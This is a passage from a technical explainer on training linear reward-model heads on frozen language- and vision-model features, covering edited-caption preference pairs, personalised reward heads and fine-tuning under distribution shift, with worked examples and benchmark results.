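The chosen captions came from PixMo, a public collection, and most of the rejected captions were edited copies of them. For example, if the original describes two brown horses beside a red fence, the edited copy describes a blue fence. About two thirds of the edits change words that describe colour, number, size or position. Others reorder the caption or attach the end of a different one, and a small share of the rejected captions belong to another photo. Simple code makes 22,000 pairs in ten seconds. The only human preference labels were in the benchmark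 that Li and colleagues used to choose the layer.

A word swap keeps the author, length and style the same, so the two captions differ only in a fact about the photo. But the loss takes eight pairs at a time and compares every original with every rejected caption, which makes 64 comparisons. Only eight of these compare a caption with its own edited copy, and the other 56 compare captions of different photos. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training never compares replies to different prompts, so it leaves the constant $c(x)$ undetermined. Here the comparisons between photos determine it, but they also let differences in length and topic affect the weights.

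### The ideal score is a ratio of probabilities

Suppose for a moment that the score could be any function of the photo and caption. The paper proves that the comparisons between photos would then favour

$$s^*(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + C,$$

where $x$ is the photo and prompt, $p$ is the probability that $y$ appears as a chosen caption, and $q$ is the probability that it appears as a rejected one. The constant $\beta$ scales the score gaps in the loss. This is a density ratio, which measures how much more likely one source is than another to produce the same text.

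For example, suppose that 80% of the original captions of one photo correctly say the fence is red and 20% say it is blue, and that the edit always swaps the two. The rejected captions are then 20% red and 80% blue. The ratio of the original share to the rejected share is 4 for red and 1/4 for blue, so with $\beta = 1$ the red caption scores $\log 16 \approx 2.77$ higher. The head learns the right colour even though a fifth of the originals are wrong. Including the comparisons between captions and their own edited copies lowers the gap to $\log 11 \approx 2.40$.

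The implicit reward in DPO has the same form, with the trained policy and its starting model as the two sources. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds on the related idea of a reward that measures the difference between two policies and guides training toward the one with the desired behaviour.

The formula has no separate term for quality. If the rejected captions all come from other photos, and mistakes are equally common for every photo and topic, the error rate cancels in the ratio. The score then measures only whether a caption's topic fits the photo. Li and colleagues tested such pairs by fine-tuning a whole 2-billion-parameter model on them. The fine-tuned model reached 99% accuracy on pairs of the same kind but only 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, a collection of labelled comparisons. Before fine-tuning, the model scored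 56.3% there when the reply it assigned the higher probability was taken as its choice.

The same problem arises when the chosen texts come from one source and the rejected texts from another. Li and colleagues trained a frozen head to prefer PixMo's human captions to Qwen's captions of the same photos. Its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench was 36.0%, well below chance. The head had learned to recognize human writing, which did not help on a benchmark where models wrote both replies. It also chose captions that mentioned absent objects 42% of the time, compared with 39% for random selection. A developer who pairs expert answers with a model's answers runs the same risk, even if the experts' answers are better.

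### The head as an average of differences

A linear head usually can't match the ideal ratio. Corollary 1 in the paper describes what it learns instead. With an equal penalty of strength $\lambda$ on all weights, the best head satisfies

$$\lambda w^* = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-\beta\, w^* \cdot d)\; d\right], \qquad d = h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}.$$

The head's direction is therefore an average of the differences in the training pairs, with each difference counted in proportion to the probability that the finished head assigns to the wrong order. Because the problem is convex, a given mix of pairs has exactly one such head, and changing the mix generally changes the head. The experiments used a variant of Adam, which can produce somewhat different weights.

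Suppose one feature records whether a caption gets the colours right and another whether it gets the positions right. A colour edit then has the difference $(1, 0)$ and a position edit has $(0, 1)$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the best weights are as follows.

| Training pairs | Weight on colour | Weight on position |
|---|---|---|
| 80% colour edits, 20% position edits | 1.48 | 0.67 |
| 20% colour edits, 80% position edits | 0.67 | 1.48 |

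Both heads rank every pair of either type correctly, so both would score 100% on a benchmark made of such pairs. But suppose one caption has the right fence colour and puts the horses on the wrong side, while another has the wrong colour and puts them on the right side. The difference is $(1, -1)$. The first head scores the caption with the right colour 0.81 higher than the other, and the second head scores it 0.81 lower.

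Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in real heads. They sorted the edits by how much each one lowered the match between photo and caption, as scored by CLIP, an older model that compares images with text. They trained one head on the quarter of edits with the smallest drops and another on the quarter with the largest, using 15,000 pairs for each.

| Test | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
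| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7% | 60.3% |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4% | 56.8% |

The 6.4-point gap on hallucination is nearly three standard errors, while the reasoning gap is less than two. Each result comes from a single training run, but heads on the 4-billion-parameter model showed a 4.4-point hallucination gap in the same direction. The two sets of edits may have produced different heads because of where the edits were in the caption, not because some were harder to see. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens, and the captions average 150 words. For 43% of the pairs, the edit came after that cutoff, so CLIP's score did not drop, and the quarter with the smallest drop came from these pairs.

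The five categories leave out one on safety and bias, where the results mostly reflect reply length. The head on the 2-billion-parameter model tended to prefer shorter replies and scored 99.8% there, while the head on the 8-billion-parameter model tended to prefer longer ones and scored 18.7%. Edits that keep the length the same don't teach the head to ignore length, because the other comparisons can still teach it to favor shorter or longer replies.

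Most other changes to training had little effect on benchmark accuracy. Changing the loss, quadrupling the number of pairs, doubling the training steps or sorting the pairs by difficulty moved accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Li and colleagues also tried 540 combinations of learning rate, penalty and $\beta$, and choosing the best one changed accuracy by only 0.03 points.

### Which layer to read

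The choice of layer mattered more. On the 4-billion-parameter model, a head that read the sixth layer below the top scored 63.3% on the five categories, compared with 57.5% for one that read the last layer. But Li and colleagues had used this benchmark to choose the layer, so the 5.8-point gain is probably too high. On VL-RewardBench, which they had not used to choose the layer, the gain was 2.1 points. For GLM-4.1V-9B, a model from another family, reading a middle layer added 6.4 points on the first benchmark and only 0.4 on the second.

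The best layer was four below the top in the smallest model, six in the next, and twelve in the two largest. Neighbouring layers did about as well, so a developer needs only a rough search.

However, quick searches can favor a method that does worse in full training. In brief tests on stored hidden states, last-token pooling performed best for three of the four model sizes. But in the only full training run that compared it with averaging over tokens, it did 7.5 points worse. This fits the earlier suggestion that last-token pooling works less well with frozen models than with fine-tuned ones.

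### What unfreezing the model adds

Li and colleagues also trained on RLAIF-V, a curated set of image-question comparisons labelled by AI. The table compares training sets of 15,000 pairs on the 2-billion-parameter model. Its last column leaves out VL-RewardBench examples that also appear in RLAIF-V.

| Training pairs | What they trained | New pairs of the same kind | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
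|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with one word swapped | Head only | 82.0% | 67.3% | 74.7% |
| RLAIF-V | Head only | 55.1% | 57.7% | 67.2% |
| RLAIF-V | Head and language model | 63.7% | 68.6% | 72.7% |

Unfreezing the language model added 11 points on Multimodal RewardBench with RLAIF-V, but fine-tuning on edited captions matched the frozen head on that benchmark only for the two largest models. For the largest model, fine-tuning did worse than the frozen head on VL-RewardBench, although Li and colleagues stopped that run early.

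The accuracy on new pairs of the same kind suggests why. The frozen features already represent whether a caption fits a photo, so a weighted sum can extract it. They contain much less of what determined the RLAIF-V labels, at least in linear form, but fine-tuning can change them to include more. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the edited captions were over twice as long. Still, a frozen head's success on edited captions doesn't reliably predict how well it would learn subtler preferences.

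The detailed benchmark results also show that heads trained on facts are better at judging facts than preferences. The head on the 32-billion-parameter model scored 73.3% overall on Multimodal RewardBench, about the same as GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at 72.8%. It beat GPT-4o on general questions about correctness, by 72.6% to 62.6%, but scored lower on general questions about preference, at 63.6% against 69.0%, because much of what people prefer in a reply has nothing to do with whether it gets a colour or number right.

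The frozen model could also judge replies better than the head's accuracy indicates. On a third benchmark, MMRB2, the same Qwen model scored 64.6% when prompted to pick the better reply, while the head scored 59.9%. The head takes less compute, since it needs only one pass per reply and the model doesn't have to write out a judgment.

### Learning from a model's own mistakes

The heads trained on edits failed to help pick the most accurate of several captions. Li and colleagues had Qwen models write 16 captions per photo and measured how often the selected caption mentioned an object that wasn't there. Captions selected by a head trained on edits mentioned absent objects more often than single captions the model wrote by always choosing the most probable next token.

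The head could still recognize the kind of error it had trained on. When Li and colleagues added copies of captions, each with one planted error, the head scored the original above its copy at least 93% of the time. But the difference was small compared with the spread of scores among the model's own captions. Those captions differ in many ways, so the penalty for one wrong fact rarely determines which ranks highest.

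They then retrained the head on the model's own correct and incorrect replies. An automatic process checked the model's answers to visual questions against the known answers, and the objects in each caption against a list of objects in the photo. This produced 3,462 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect reply to the same prompt. The table shows the percentage of selected captions that mention an absent object, for two sets of photos.

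| Photos and caption writer | Single caption | Head trained on edits | Head trained on checked errors | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, 2B model | 34.6% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 6.6% |
| First set, 8B model | 37.4% | 40.0% | 33.2% | 9.0% |
| Second set, 2B model | 36.2% | 39.6% | 29.4% | 5.6% |
| Second set, 8B model | 40.2% | 41.4% | 34.4% | 9.4% |

The retrained head reduced the rate by 5.1 points on average (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). When Li and colleagues removed all training pairs from the second set of photos, the head still lowered the rate there by 4.1 points. A perfect selector would do better than the retrained head, as the last column shows. The same check supplied the training labels for captions and measured the result. A head could improve on this check by preferring captions that name fewer objects, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

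Retraining lowered accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 67.9% to 61.5%, probably because the new pairs reflect one model's own mistakes, while the benchmark compares replies from other models, with errors that annotators selected. This loss may be avoidable, since on the 4-billion-parameter model, a head trained first on edits and then on checked errors scored 69.0%, slightly above the 68.0% for a head trained only on edits.

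Benchmark accuracy also poorly predicted how well a head selected answers on other tasks. On a set of hard visual questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's most common answer was right 66.8% of the time. Selecting answers with a head on the smallest model raised this to 77.6%. A head on the 8-billion-parameter model reached only 74.0%, although it had done better on the five benchmark categories. Choosing the answer with the highest probability under the smallest model, without a trained head, gave 76.0%. On two standard sets of visual questions, choosing the most common answer beat the heads by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

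Li and colleagues also used DPO to train the caption writer on pairs of its own outputs. The share of captions mentioning objects not in the image fell from 44.6% to 39.0% when a head selected the pairs and to 41.2% when the pairs were random, so much of the improvement didn't depend on the head's selection.

### A text reward model from web pages

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, used a similar loss for text. They split web pages about mathematics into an opening and a continuation. The real continuation was the chosen text, and continuations of other pages in the same batch were the rejected ones. They fine-tuned the whole model, whereas the caption study trained only the heads.

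On RewardBench 2, training on 11 million tokens of web text raised average accuracy by up to 7.7 points and mathematics accuracy by up to 16.1 points. A model based on Llama-3.2-3B reached only 36.2%, compared with about 26% for randomly initialized heads and 74.7% for a model of the same size trained on curated preferences.

In the caption experiments, the model learned little beyond topic from rejected texts taken from unrelated sources, so it is somewhat surprising that such texts helped here. Perhaps recognizing the right continuation of a mathematical text requires following some of the argument. Fine-tuning may also have improved the features, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from what the head learned from the comparisons.

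Fan and colleagues then used a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B to train other models by reinforcement learning. As a control, they repeated the training using the same reward model with an untrained head. With the trained head, Llama-3.2-3B improved from 26.8% to 42.0% on competition mathematics. With the untrained head, it reached 39.9%, so most of the improvement did not depend on training the head. Across four such tests, scores were only 0.7 to 2.1 points higher with the trained head.

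Web text may be more useful as a first stage. When Fan and colleagues then trained on curated preferences, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 10.4 points for the model already trained on web text, 6.5 points for the plain base model, and 13.1 points for a version already trained to follow instructions.

### From captions to text replies

The density ratio and Corollary 1 apply to text as well, since neither depends on where the features come from. The experimental results vary in how well they are supported for text, and training on a model's own checked outputs has the best support. SWIFT, the small gated head by Guo and colleagues, was trained this way on text and beat a large reward model fine-tuned on similar solutions. Its average advantage was 6.4 points on competition mathematics but only 0.6 on GSM8K, a set of easier problems. A program can check the answers in both tasks.

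How much the choice of layer matters probably depends on what the head has to detect. Galatolo and Beloucif's text probes did best in the middle-to-late layers, as the caption heads did. But when Guo and colleagues tested whether correct solutions could be identified from hidden states, accuracy was about 80% at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) varied the comparisons used to train a head on a frozen text model, Gemma 2. Its method asks people to label pairs whose order is still uncertain, even when the size of the score gap is less certain for other pairs. This produced more accurate heads from the same number of labels. The theory assumes that one true weight vector explains all the labels, so the choice of pairs affects how fast the head learns but not what it should learn. The caption experiments changed the rule for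 which text counts as better, and so changed what the head should learn.

Editing text replies is harder than editing captions. A model can check a caption that says a fence is red against the photo, but it can detect a changed date in a history answer only if it has learned the correct date. Useful edits often require rewriting a sentence, which can also change its style. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a language model rewrite replies so that they differ mainly in one relevant quality. To counter unintended changes, it adds pairs in which neither reply answers the question and labels them as ties. If only one reply in such a pair has bullet points, training on the tie discourages the reward model from rewarding bullet points on their own.

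A tie can give a linear head information that a word swap leaves out. If the loss counts a tie as half a win for each reply, it is lowest when $w \cdot d = 0$. When two replies differ only in length, a tie between them therefore pushes the weight on length toward zero.

Developers can also reweight the training pairs in an existing dataset. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how giving each pair more weight would affect a reward model's errors on different kinds of test, then retrains the model on the reweighted pairs to reduce its reliance on surface cues. This should be easier for a frozen head, because Corollary 1 shows directly how each pair's weight enters the solution.

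None of these experiments trains a linear head on frozen text features with one-fact edits and compares it with full fine-tuning on the same pairs. Even if such a head worked well, it would mostly have learned about accuracy. Changing the colour of a goldfish in a poem doesn't make the poem worse. For humour or warmth, someone still has to decide which version is better, and people may disagree.

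## Conflicting qualities and disagreeing people

A linear head gives each feature a fixed weight. If helpfulness has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.5, two units of brevity make up for one unit of lost helpfulness. This trade-off is the same for a question about contract law and a request for a phone number, unless the features already combine the prompt with the reply. It is also the same for every reader, although some of the people who supplied the labels may want opposite things.

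### What pooling does to a minority

Suppose 60% of people always prefer a detailed reply to a brief one, and the other 40% always prefer the brief one. Everyone labels the same number of pairs, and the two replies in a pair differ by one unit of a single feature, detail. The loss on the pooled labels is lowest when the head's predicted probability matches the share of labels:

$$\sigma(w) = 0.6, \qquad w = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

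Since the weight is positive, the head ranks the detailed reply first in every pair. Its accuracy is 60% overall, but 100% for the majority and 0% for the minority. More labels, better features of the replies or a larger head wouldn't help, because different people give the same pair opposite labels. To predict both groups' labels, the head would need information about who is reading.

If every individual chose the detailed reply 60% of the time at random, the disagreement would be label noise, and no predictor could exceed 60% accuracy. If instead 60% of people always chose it and the rest never did, a separate head for each group could reach 100%. The pooled labels would look the same in both cases, so we can tell them apart only if the dataset records who gave each label. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally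 that choosing a reply after learning who the reader is does at least as well on average as choosing one for everybody.

Optimization makes the imbalance worse. Suppose a policy starts by writing detailed and brief replies equally often, and a developer optimizes it against this head with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$. At the optimum, the odds of a detailed reply are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so 98% of replies are detailed.

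The head also follows the majority of labels, which may not be the majority of people. If the people who like brevity each label twice as many pairs as the others, they supply 57% of the labels, and the ranking reverses. This could easily happen, since a small group of crowdworkers supplied most of the HH-RLHF labels at one stage.

A developer could instead try to protect the group that does worst. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a MaxMin objective that does this. For a single head in the example, minimizing the larger of the two groups' losses gives $w = 0$. The head then ignores detail altogether, so its accuracy is 50% for both groups, with ties counted as half.

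### Labelled heads and a gate that reads the prompt

One remedy is to use several heads and let the prompt determine how much each one counts. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM with 19 linear heads. Each head predicts one kind of rating, such as honesty, verbosity or the readability of code. A small network, the gate, reads the prompt's hidden state and outputs 19 weights $g_i(x)$, which are never negative and add up to 1. The score is

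$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}\big), \qquad r_i = w_i \cdot h(x,y).$$

Most of the ratings rise with verbosity, and the $\lambda_i$ term corrects for this. Wang and colleagues chose each $\lambda_i$ to remove the correlation on UltraFeedback, so the correction may be too strong or too weak on other data. The gate's weights are constant for any one prompt, so the score is still a weighted sum of the reply's hidden state, but the weights in that sum can now differ between a contract question and a request for a phone number.

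Wang and colleagues kept the language model frozen and trained in two stages. They first fitted the 19 heads by linear regression to ratings from eight datasets, with some ratings from people and others from GPT-4. They then froze the heads and trained the gate on comparisons from ten datasets, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the single-score reward model that supplied its features. Accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning and from 65.1% to 76.8% on difficult chat comparisons, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. The gains may come partly from the additional training data, which included 80,000 pairs from a mathematical reasoning dataset. A fairer comparison would train a single linear head on the same data and features, but the paper doesn't report one.

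The frozen features in ArmoRM came from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model, a version of Llama 3 8B already fine-tuned on preference comparisons. ArmoRM therefore shows that new heads can make better use of a reward model's features, but not that pretraining alone produces features good enough for this.

The gate does not help with disagreement between people either. Two readers who send the same prompt get the same 19 weights, so the minority in the example would still get detailed replies.

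### Whether the heads match their names

Labelled heads could let a developer see why a reply scored well, if the labels are accurate. An informal audit in 2026 tested the labels by counting how often each ArmoRM head gave the higher score to the reply that people preferred. On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, only one of the 19 heads reached the audit's threshold of 65%, and the helpfulness head gave the preferred reply the higher score 42.9% of the time. On RewardBench, 17 heads reached the threshold.

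The HH-RLHF result is weak evidence that the heads are mislabelled. Linear probes trained on that dataset reach only about 60%, so few heads trained for another purpose are likely to reach 65%. The audit also used the first 800 pairs in the file instead of a random sample, and treated judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness alike, although the safer reply may be less helpful. The verbosity head's 39% accuracy may only mean that people tended to prefer the shorter reply in these pairs.

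A second, better-designed test used HelpSteer2, in which people rated individual replies from 0 to 4 on five qualities, each of which has a matching ArmoRM head. The audit selected pairs of replies that differed by at least two points on one quality and at most one point on each of the others.

| Quality that differs | Accuracy of the matching head |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | 95.0% |
| Complexity | 85.7% |
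| Coherence | 67.1% |
| Helpfulness | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 64.5% |

The verbosity and complexity heads seem to track the qualities they are named after, though the complexity figure comes from only 35 pairs. The other three heads track theirs much more loosely. On the HH-RLHF replies, the helpfulness and correctness scores had a rank correlation of 0.94, so the two heads provide almost the same information. All five qualities come from the rating scheme of HelpSteer, which was part of ArmoRM's training data, so the heads may track them less well under other definitions.

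A more serious problem is that the audit reports results for heads called engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, none of which is among the 19 that Wang and colleagues list. The audit probably mislabeled some of the outputs. The five names in the table are on the list, so those results are the most credible.

*reward-lens* (2026) examined where in the network ArmoRM's preferences form by recording the layer at which the score gap between two replies first reached half its final size. In a single-score Skywork model, this happened about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier on average, and the layer varied much more between pairs of replies. The paper attributes the difference to ArmoRM's several heads and gate, which is plausible, but the two models also differ in how their features were trained.

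### Directions without labels

ArmoRM needs separate ratings for each quality, which are expensive to collect. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, tried to obtain several heads from ordinary comparisons. Their Decomposed Reward Models start from about 550,000 difference vectors $d_i = h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}$, computed with a frozen model. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most, by solving

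$$\Sigma w_j = \mu_j w_j, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^{\top},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the variance along $w_j$. Each direction serves as a head. For a new user, the method computes each head's average Bradley-Terry loss $L_j$ on a few of that user's labelled pairs, and combines the top 100 heads:

$$w_{\text{user}} = \sum_j k_j w_j, \qquad k_j = \frac{e^{-L_j}}{\sum_l e^{-L_l}}.$$

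The directions PCA finds hardly depend on the preference labels, because swapping the chosen and rejected replies turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$, which leaves $d_i d_i^{\top}$ unchanged. The labels affect the directions only through the average that is subtracted when the differences are centred, as Luo and colleagues assume they have been. PCA therefore finds how replies differ, and the user's own labels determine which of those differences matter to that user.

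Luo and colleagues argue that preference training itself leads toward the PCA directions, but their derivation does not show this. They approximate $1 - \sigma(t)$ by $\tfrac{1}{2} + ct$ without working out $c$, which is $-\tfrac{1}{4}$. Because $c$ is negative, the best weight vector with centred differences and a penalty on large weights is zero, not a principal component. The case for the method therefore has to rest on its experimental results.

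The main test used five categories of comparison, including humour, scientific rigour and storytelling. Each category stood in for a user, and five labelled pairs set that user's weights. The random heads in the table used the same labels and the same formula for $k_j$.

| Frozen features | Single head | Random heads | PCA heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
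| Llama-3-8B reward model | 84.4% | 82.3% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

With the Gemma-2B reward model, random heads account for 13 of the 19 points gained over the single head, so adapting to the category evidently helps a lot for this model, even with arbitrary directions. PCA makes a larger difference for the other two models.

The last row comes closest to testing features without reward-model training, and its gain is only five points. The paper's text gives this gain as 26%, which matches the relative improvement over random heads. Instruction-tuned models have often had some preference training too, so even this row doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

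A category such as humour is also easier to learn than a person's preferences, because all of its labels follow one criterion. A real user may want humour in a toast and rigour in a physics answer, but the combined head applies the same fixed weight vector to both.

### A few weights for each person

A separate linear head for each person would have thousands of weights, far too many to learn from ten labels. Barreto and colleagues instead learn a small set of reward features $\phi(x,y)$ that everyone shares, and give each person $h$ a short weight vector:

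$$r_h(x,y) = w_h \cdot \phi(x,y).$$

They trained Gemma 1.1 2B to produce 32 such features, using comparisons that recorded which rater gave each label. They then froze the model and fit $w_h$ for new raters by logistic regression. The raters were simulated, and each liked or disliked each of 13 properties that a program can compute, such as a reply's length or number of adverbs.

On 500 new simulated users with ten labels per user, the shared features reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for a generic reward model. Accuracy rose to 76.6% with 30 labels and 79.0% with 90. With five labels it was 58.9%, below the generic model, so a developer would do better to use the generic score until a user has supplied enough labels.

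Barreto and colleagues also froze the generic model and fitted a personal head of 1,024 weights on its features. With ten labels, the head scored 62.9%, almost the same as no adaptation. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing between raters don't capture how people differ. But ten labels are very few for fitting 1,024 weights, and the learning rate was low enough that the heads may have barely changed from their initial weights.

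Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, provide evidence that generic features can be enough. Their method keeps a reward model's 4,096-number hidden state $e(x,y)$ frozen and computes

$$r_i(x,y) = w_i^{\top} A\, e(x,y).$$

The matrix $A$ turns the hidden state into a few basic scores, and $w_i$ holds person $i$'s weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1. Bose and colleagues learn $A$ from many people's labels together. For a new person, they keep $A$ fixed and fit only $w_i$.

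In the 60/40 example, $A$ could produce two scores, one equal to 5 times the detail and the other to −5 times the detail. People who like detail would have weights $(1, 0)$, and people who like brevity would have $(0, 1)$. A single label would show which group a new person belongs to, because other people's labels have already identified detail as the feature that matters.

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later compared LoRe with a single head on features from a newer version of the same kind of reward model. The table collects results for people who were not in the training data. The generic model in the first row is fully fine-tuned, while the other rows are for heads on frozen features.

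| Experiment | New people | Labels each | One score for all | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 500 simulated users | 10 | 62.6% | 70.5% |
| Bose and colleagues, PersonalLLM | 1,000 simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Bose and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 20 annotators | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Bose and colleagues, PRISM conversations | 643 participants | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
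| Xu and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | real users | 12 | 78.1% | 78.4% |

The PRISM result is the most striking because it involves hundreds of real people from many countries. A larger generic model may not close the gap. In *P-GenRM* (2026), fine-tuned reward models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters both scored about 63% on a version of PRISM, though the test pairs may differ.

Still, ten points is a surprisingly large gain from four labels per person. Some of the gain may come from learning a better-constrained set of scores, which would help even without personal weights. Giving every new person the average weights of the training participants would separate the two effects, but the published comparison doesn't include this test.

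Gains on the other real-user datasets are smaller. On Reddit summaries, Xu and colleagues found that LoRe raised accuracy from 64.3% to 68.4%, a smaller gain than in the original paper. On Chatbot Arena the gain was 0.3 points, less than the two to three points by which results varied between runs. Perhaps these users mostly agreed with one another, or 12 labels were too few to show where they differed.

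LoRe's features, like ArmoRM's, came from a model already trained on preferences. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an ordinary language model represents individual tastes well enough for them to be identified from a handful of labels.

#### Adding replies that nobody has labelled

Xu and colleagues' method, PerSPL, uses the same head as LoRe but adds a large pool of unlabelled replies. It predicts whether a person would like each reply and trains on the high-confidence predictions. This requires scores that are comparable across prompts, but Bradley-Terry training leaves the per-prompt constant $c(x)$ undetermined.

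PerSPL therefore penalizes the square of each pair's average score, which pushes the averages for all prompts toward zero. It then uses the person's labelled pairs to estimate how likely that person is to choose a reply with a given score.

For new users, PerSPL reached 81.0% on Chatbot Arena and 70.1% on Reddit summaries, compared with 78.4% and 68.4% for LoRe. This suggests that a shortage of labels at least partly limited LoRe, and that the frozen features contained somewhat more useful information than LoRe extracted.

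### People with unusual tastes

Personal weights can only recombine the scores that the shared features provide. If none of the training raters cared about humour, the features may not include it, in which case no choice of weights will satisfy someone who does. Average accuracy can hide this problem, because a method can improve results for most people while failing a few completely.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Adapts to Any* that ordinary training neglects people with unusual needs because it minimizes the average error. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, also gives each person a few weights over shared scores. It learns starting weights that adapt well after a few updates, and it gives people with high losses more influence on the shared scores. Careless labelling can also cause high losses, so the method may give noisy labels extra influence.

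In Xu and colleagues' tests on new users, Meta Reward Modeling scored 69.8% on Reddit summaries, slightly above LoRe, and 77.2% on Chatbot Arena, slightly below the single head. These are averages over users, so they don't show whether the method helped the people it was designed for.

Recruiting more raters is a more direct remedy. Barreto and colleagues analyse how far the loss measured on $m$ raters, with $n$ labels each, can be from the loss over the whole population. The error depends on the variance

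$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right),$$

where $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variation in loss across one person's comparisons and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variation between people. If both equal 1, then 1,000 labels from 10 raters give a variance of 0.101, while 1,000 labels from 500 raters give 0.003. Collecting more labels from the same 10 people can never bring the variance below 0.1.

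The raters also have to resemble the eventual users. When Barreto and colleagues drew simulated raters and users from different distributions, accuracy fell for both the generic model and the one with personal weights. The generic model's accuracy fell much more because it could not adjust to the new users.

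## Frozen heads and fine-tuned models under distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a reward model learns from and the data it scores later. It can come from new users, new prompts, different models writing the replies, or different rules for annotators. Fine-tuning usually gives better accuracy on data like the training data, because it can change the features to suit the labels. The argument for freezing is that changing the features this way can make them worse for data unlike the training data.

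The evidence for this argument is strong in image classification and much weaker for human preferences. In the most direct test on text, a frozen head clearly beat a fine-tuned model in only one of six comparisons on shifted data. Fine-tuning while keeping the features close to their original values seems to work better than either a frozen head or ordinary fine-tuning.

### How fine-tuning can damage good features

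*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared the two methods on ten distribution shifts in image classification. In one, DomainNet, a network learned to recognize objects in sketches and then had to recognize them in photos, clip art and paintings. In another, it learned to classify satellite images of North America and then had to classify images of Africa and Europe.

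| What they trained | Familiar data | Shifted data, average | CIFAR-10.1 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% | 82.7% | 79.7% |
| Whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% | 92.3% | 55.5% |
| Head first, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% | 93.5% | 80.7% |

Compared with training only a head on frozen features, fine-tuning the whole network raised accuracy by about two points on familiar data and lowered it by about seven under shift. The frozen features did better on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators deliberately copied how the original images were collected, so the shift was small.

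The theory behind these results uses a very simple network. A matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ into features, and a head $v$ turns the features into a score, $v \cdot Bx$. With squared error, one training example with correct score $y$ changes the features by

$$\Delta B \propto (y - v \cdot Bx)\, v x^{\top}.$$

If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input $x$ ($x^{\top}u = 0$), training never changes $Bu$. The features therefore change only along directions that the training data cover. But the head applies to all inputs, and it has adapted to the changed features.

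Suppose each input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct score is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The pretrained network computes one feature, $x_1 + x_2$, and every training example has $x_2 = 0$. A head trained on the frozen feature learns a weight of 2, so its score is correct on every input, including those where $x_2$ is not 0.

Suppose we now train the head and the feature together, starting from a head weight of zero. The head's weight and the feature's coefficient on $x_1$ both grow until their product is 2. With small steps, gradient descent keeps the difference between their squares at 1, so the head's weight ends at about 1.25 and the coefficient at about 1.60. The coefficient on $x_2$ is still 1. The trained model computes $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$, which is correct on all the training examples and wrong elsewhere. For two replies whose inputs differ by $(1, -1.2)$, the correct score gap is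 $-0.4$, but this model gives $+0.5$ and ranks the replies in the wrong order.

The problem is that the starting head is wrong, so the head and the features both have to move before the model fits the training data. A common shorthand for this result is that a random head sends large gradients into the features, but the theorem holds even for infinitely small steps. In the example, the head starts at zero, so the feature receives no gradient on the first step.

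This is also why it helps to train the head on frozen features before fine-tuning everything. In the example, the head would start at 2, so the training error would be zero and fine-tuning would change nothing. In a real network the first head is imperfect, but the features still change much less. On one dataset, Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188, compared with 0.0011 when they trained the head first.

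Stopping fine-tuning early is not a substitute for freezing the features, because the theorem's minimum error on shifted data applies throughout training. In the experiments, even when the researchers used the shifted data to choose the learning rate and stopping point for both methods, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for the frozen features.

#### When the argument applies

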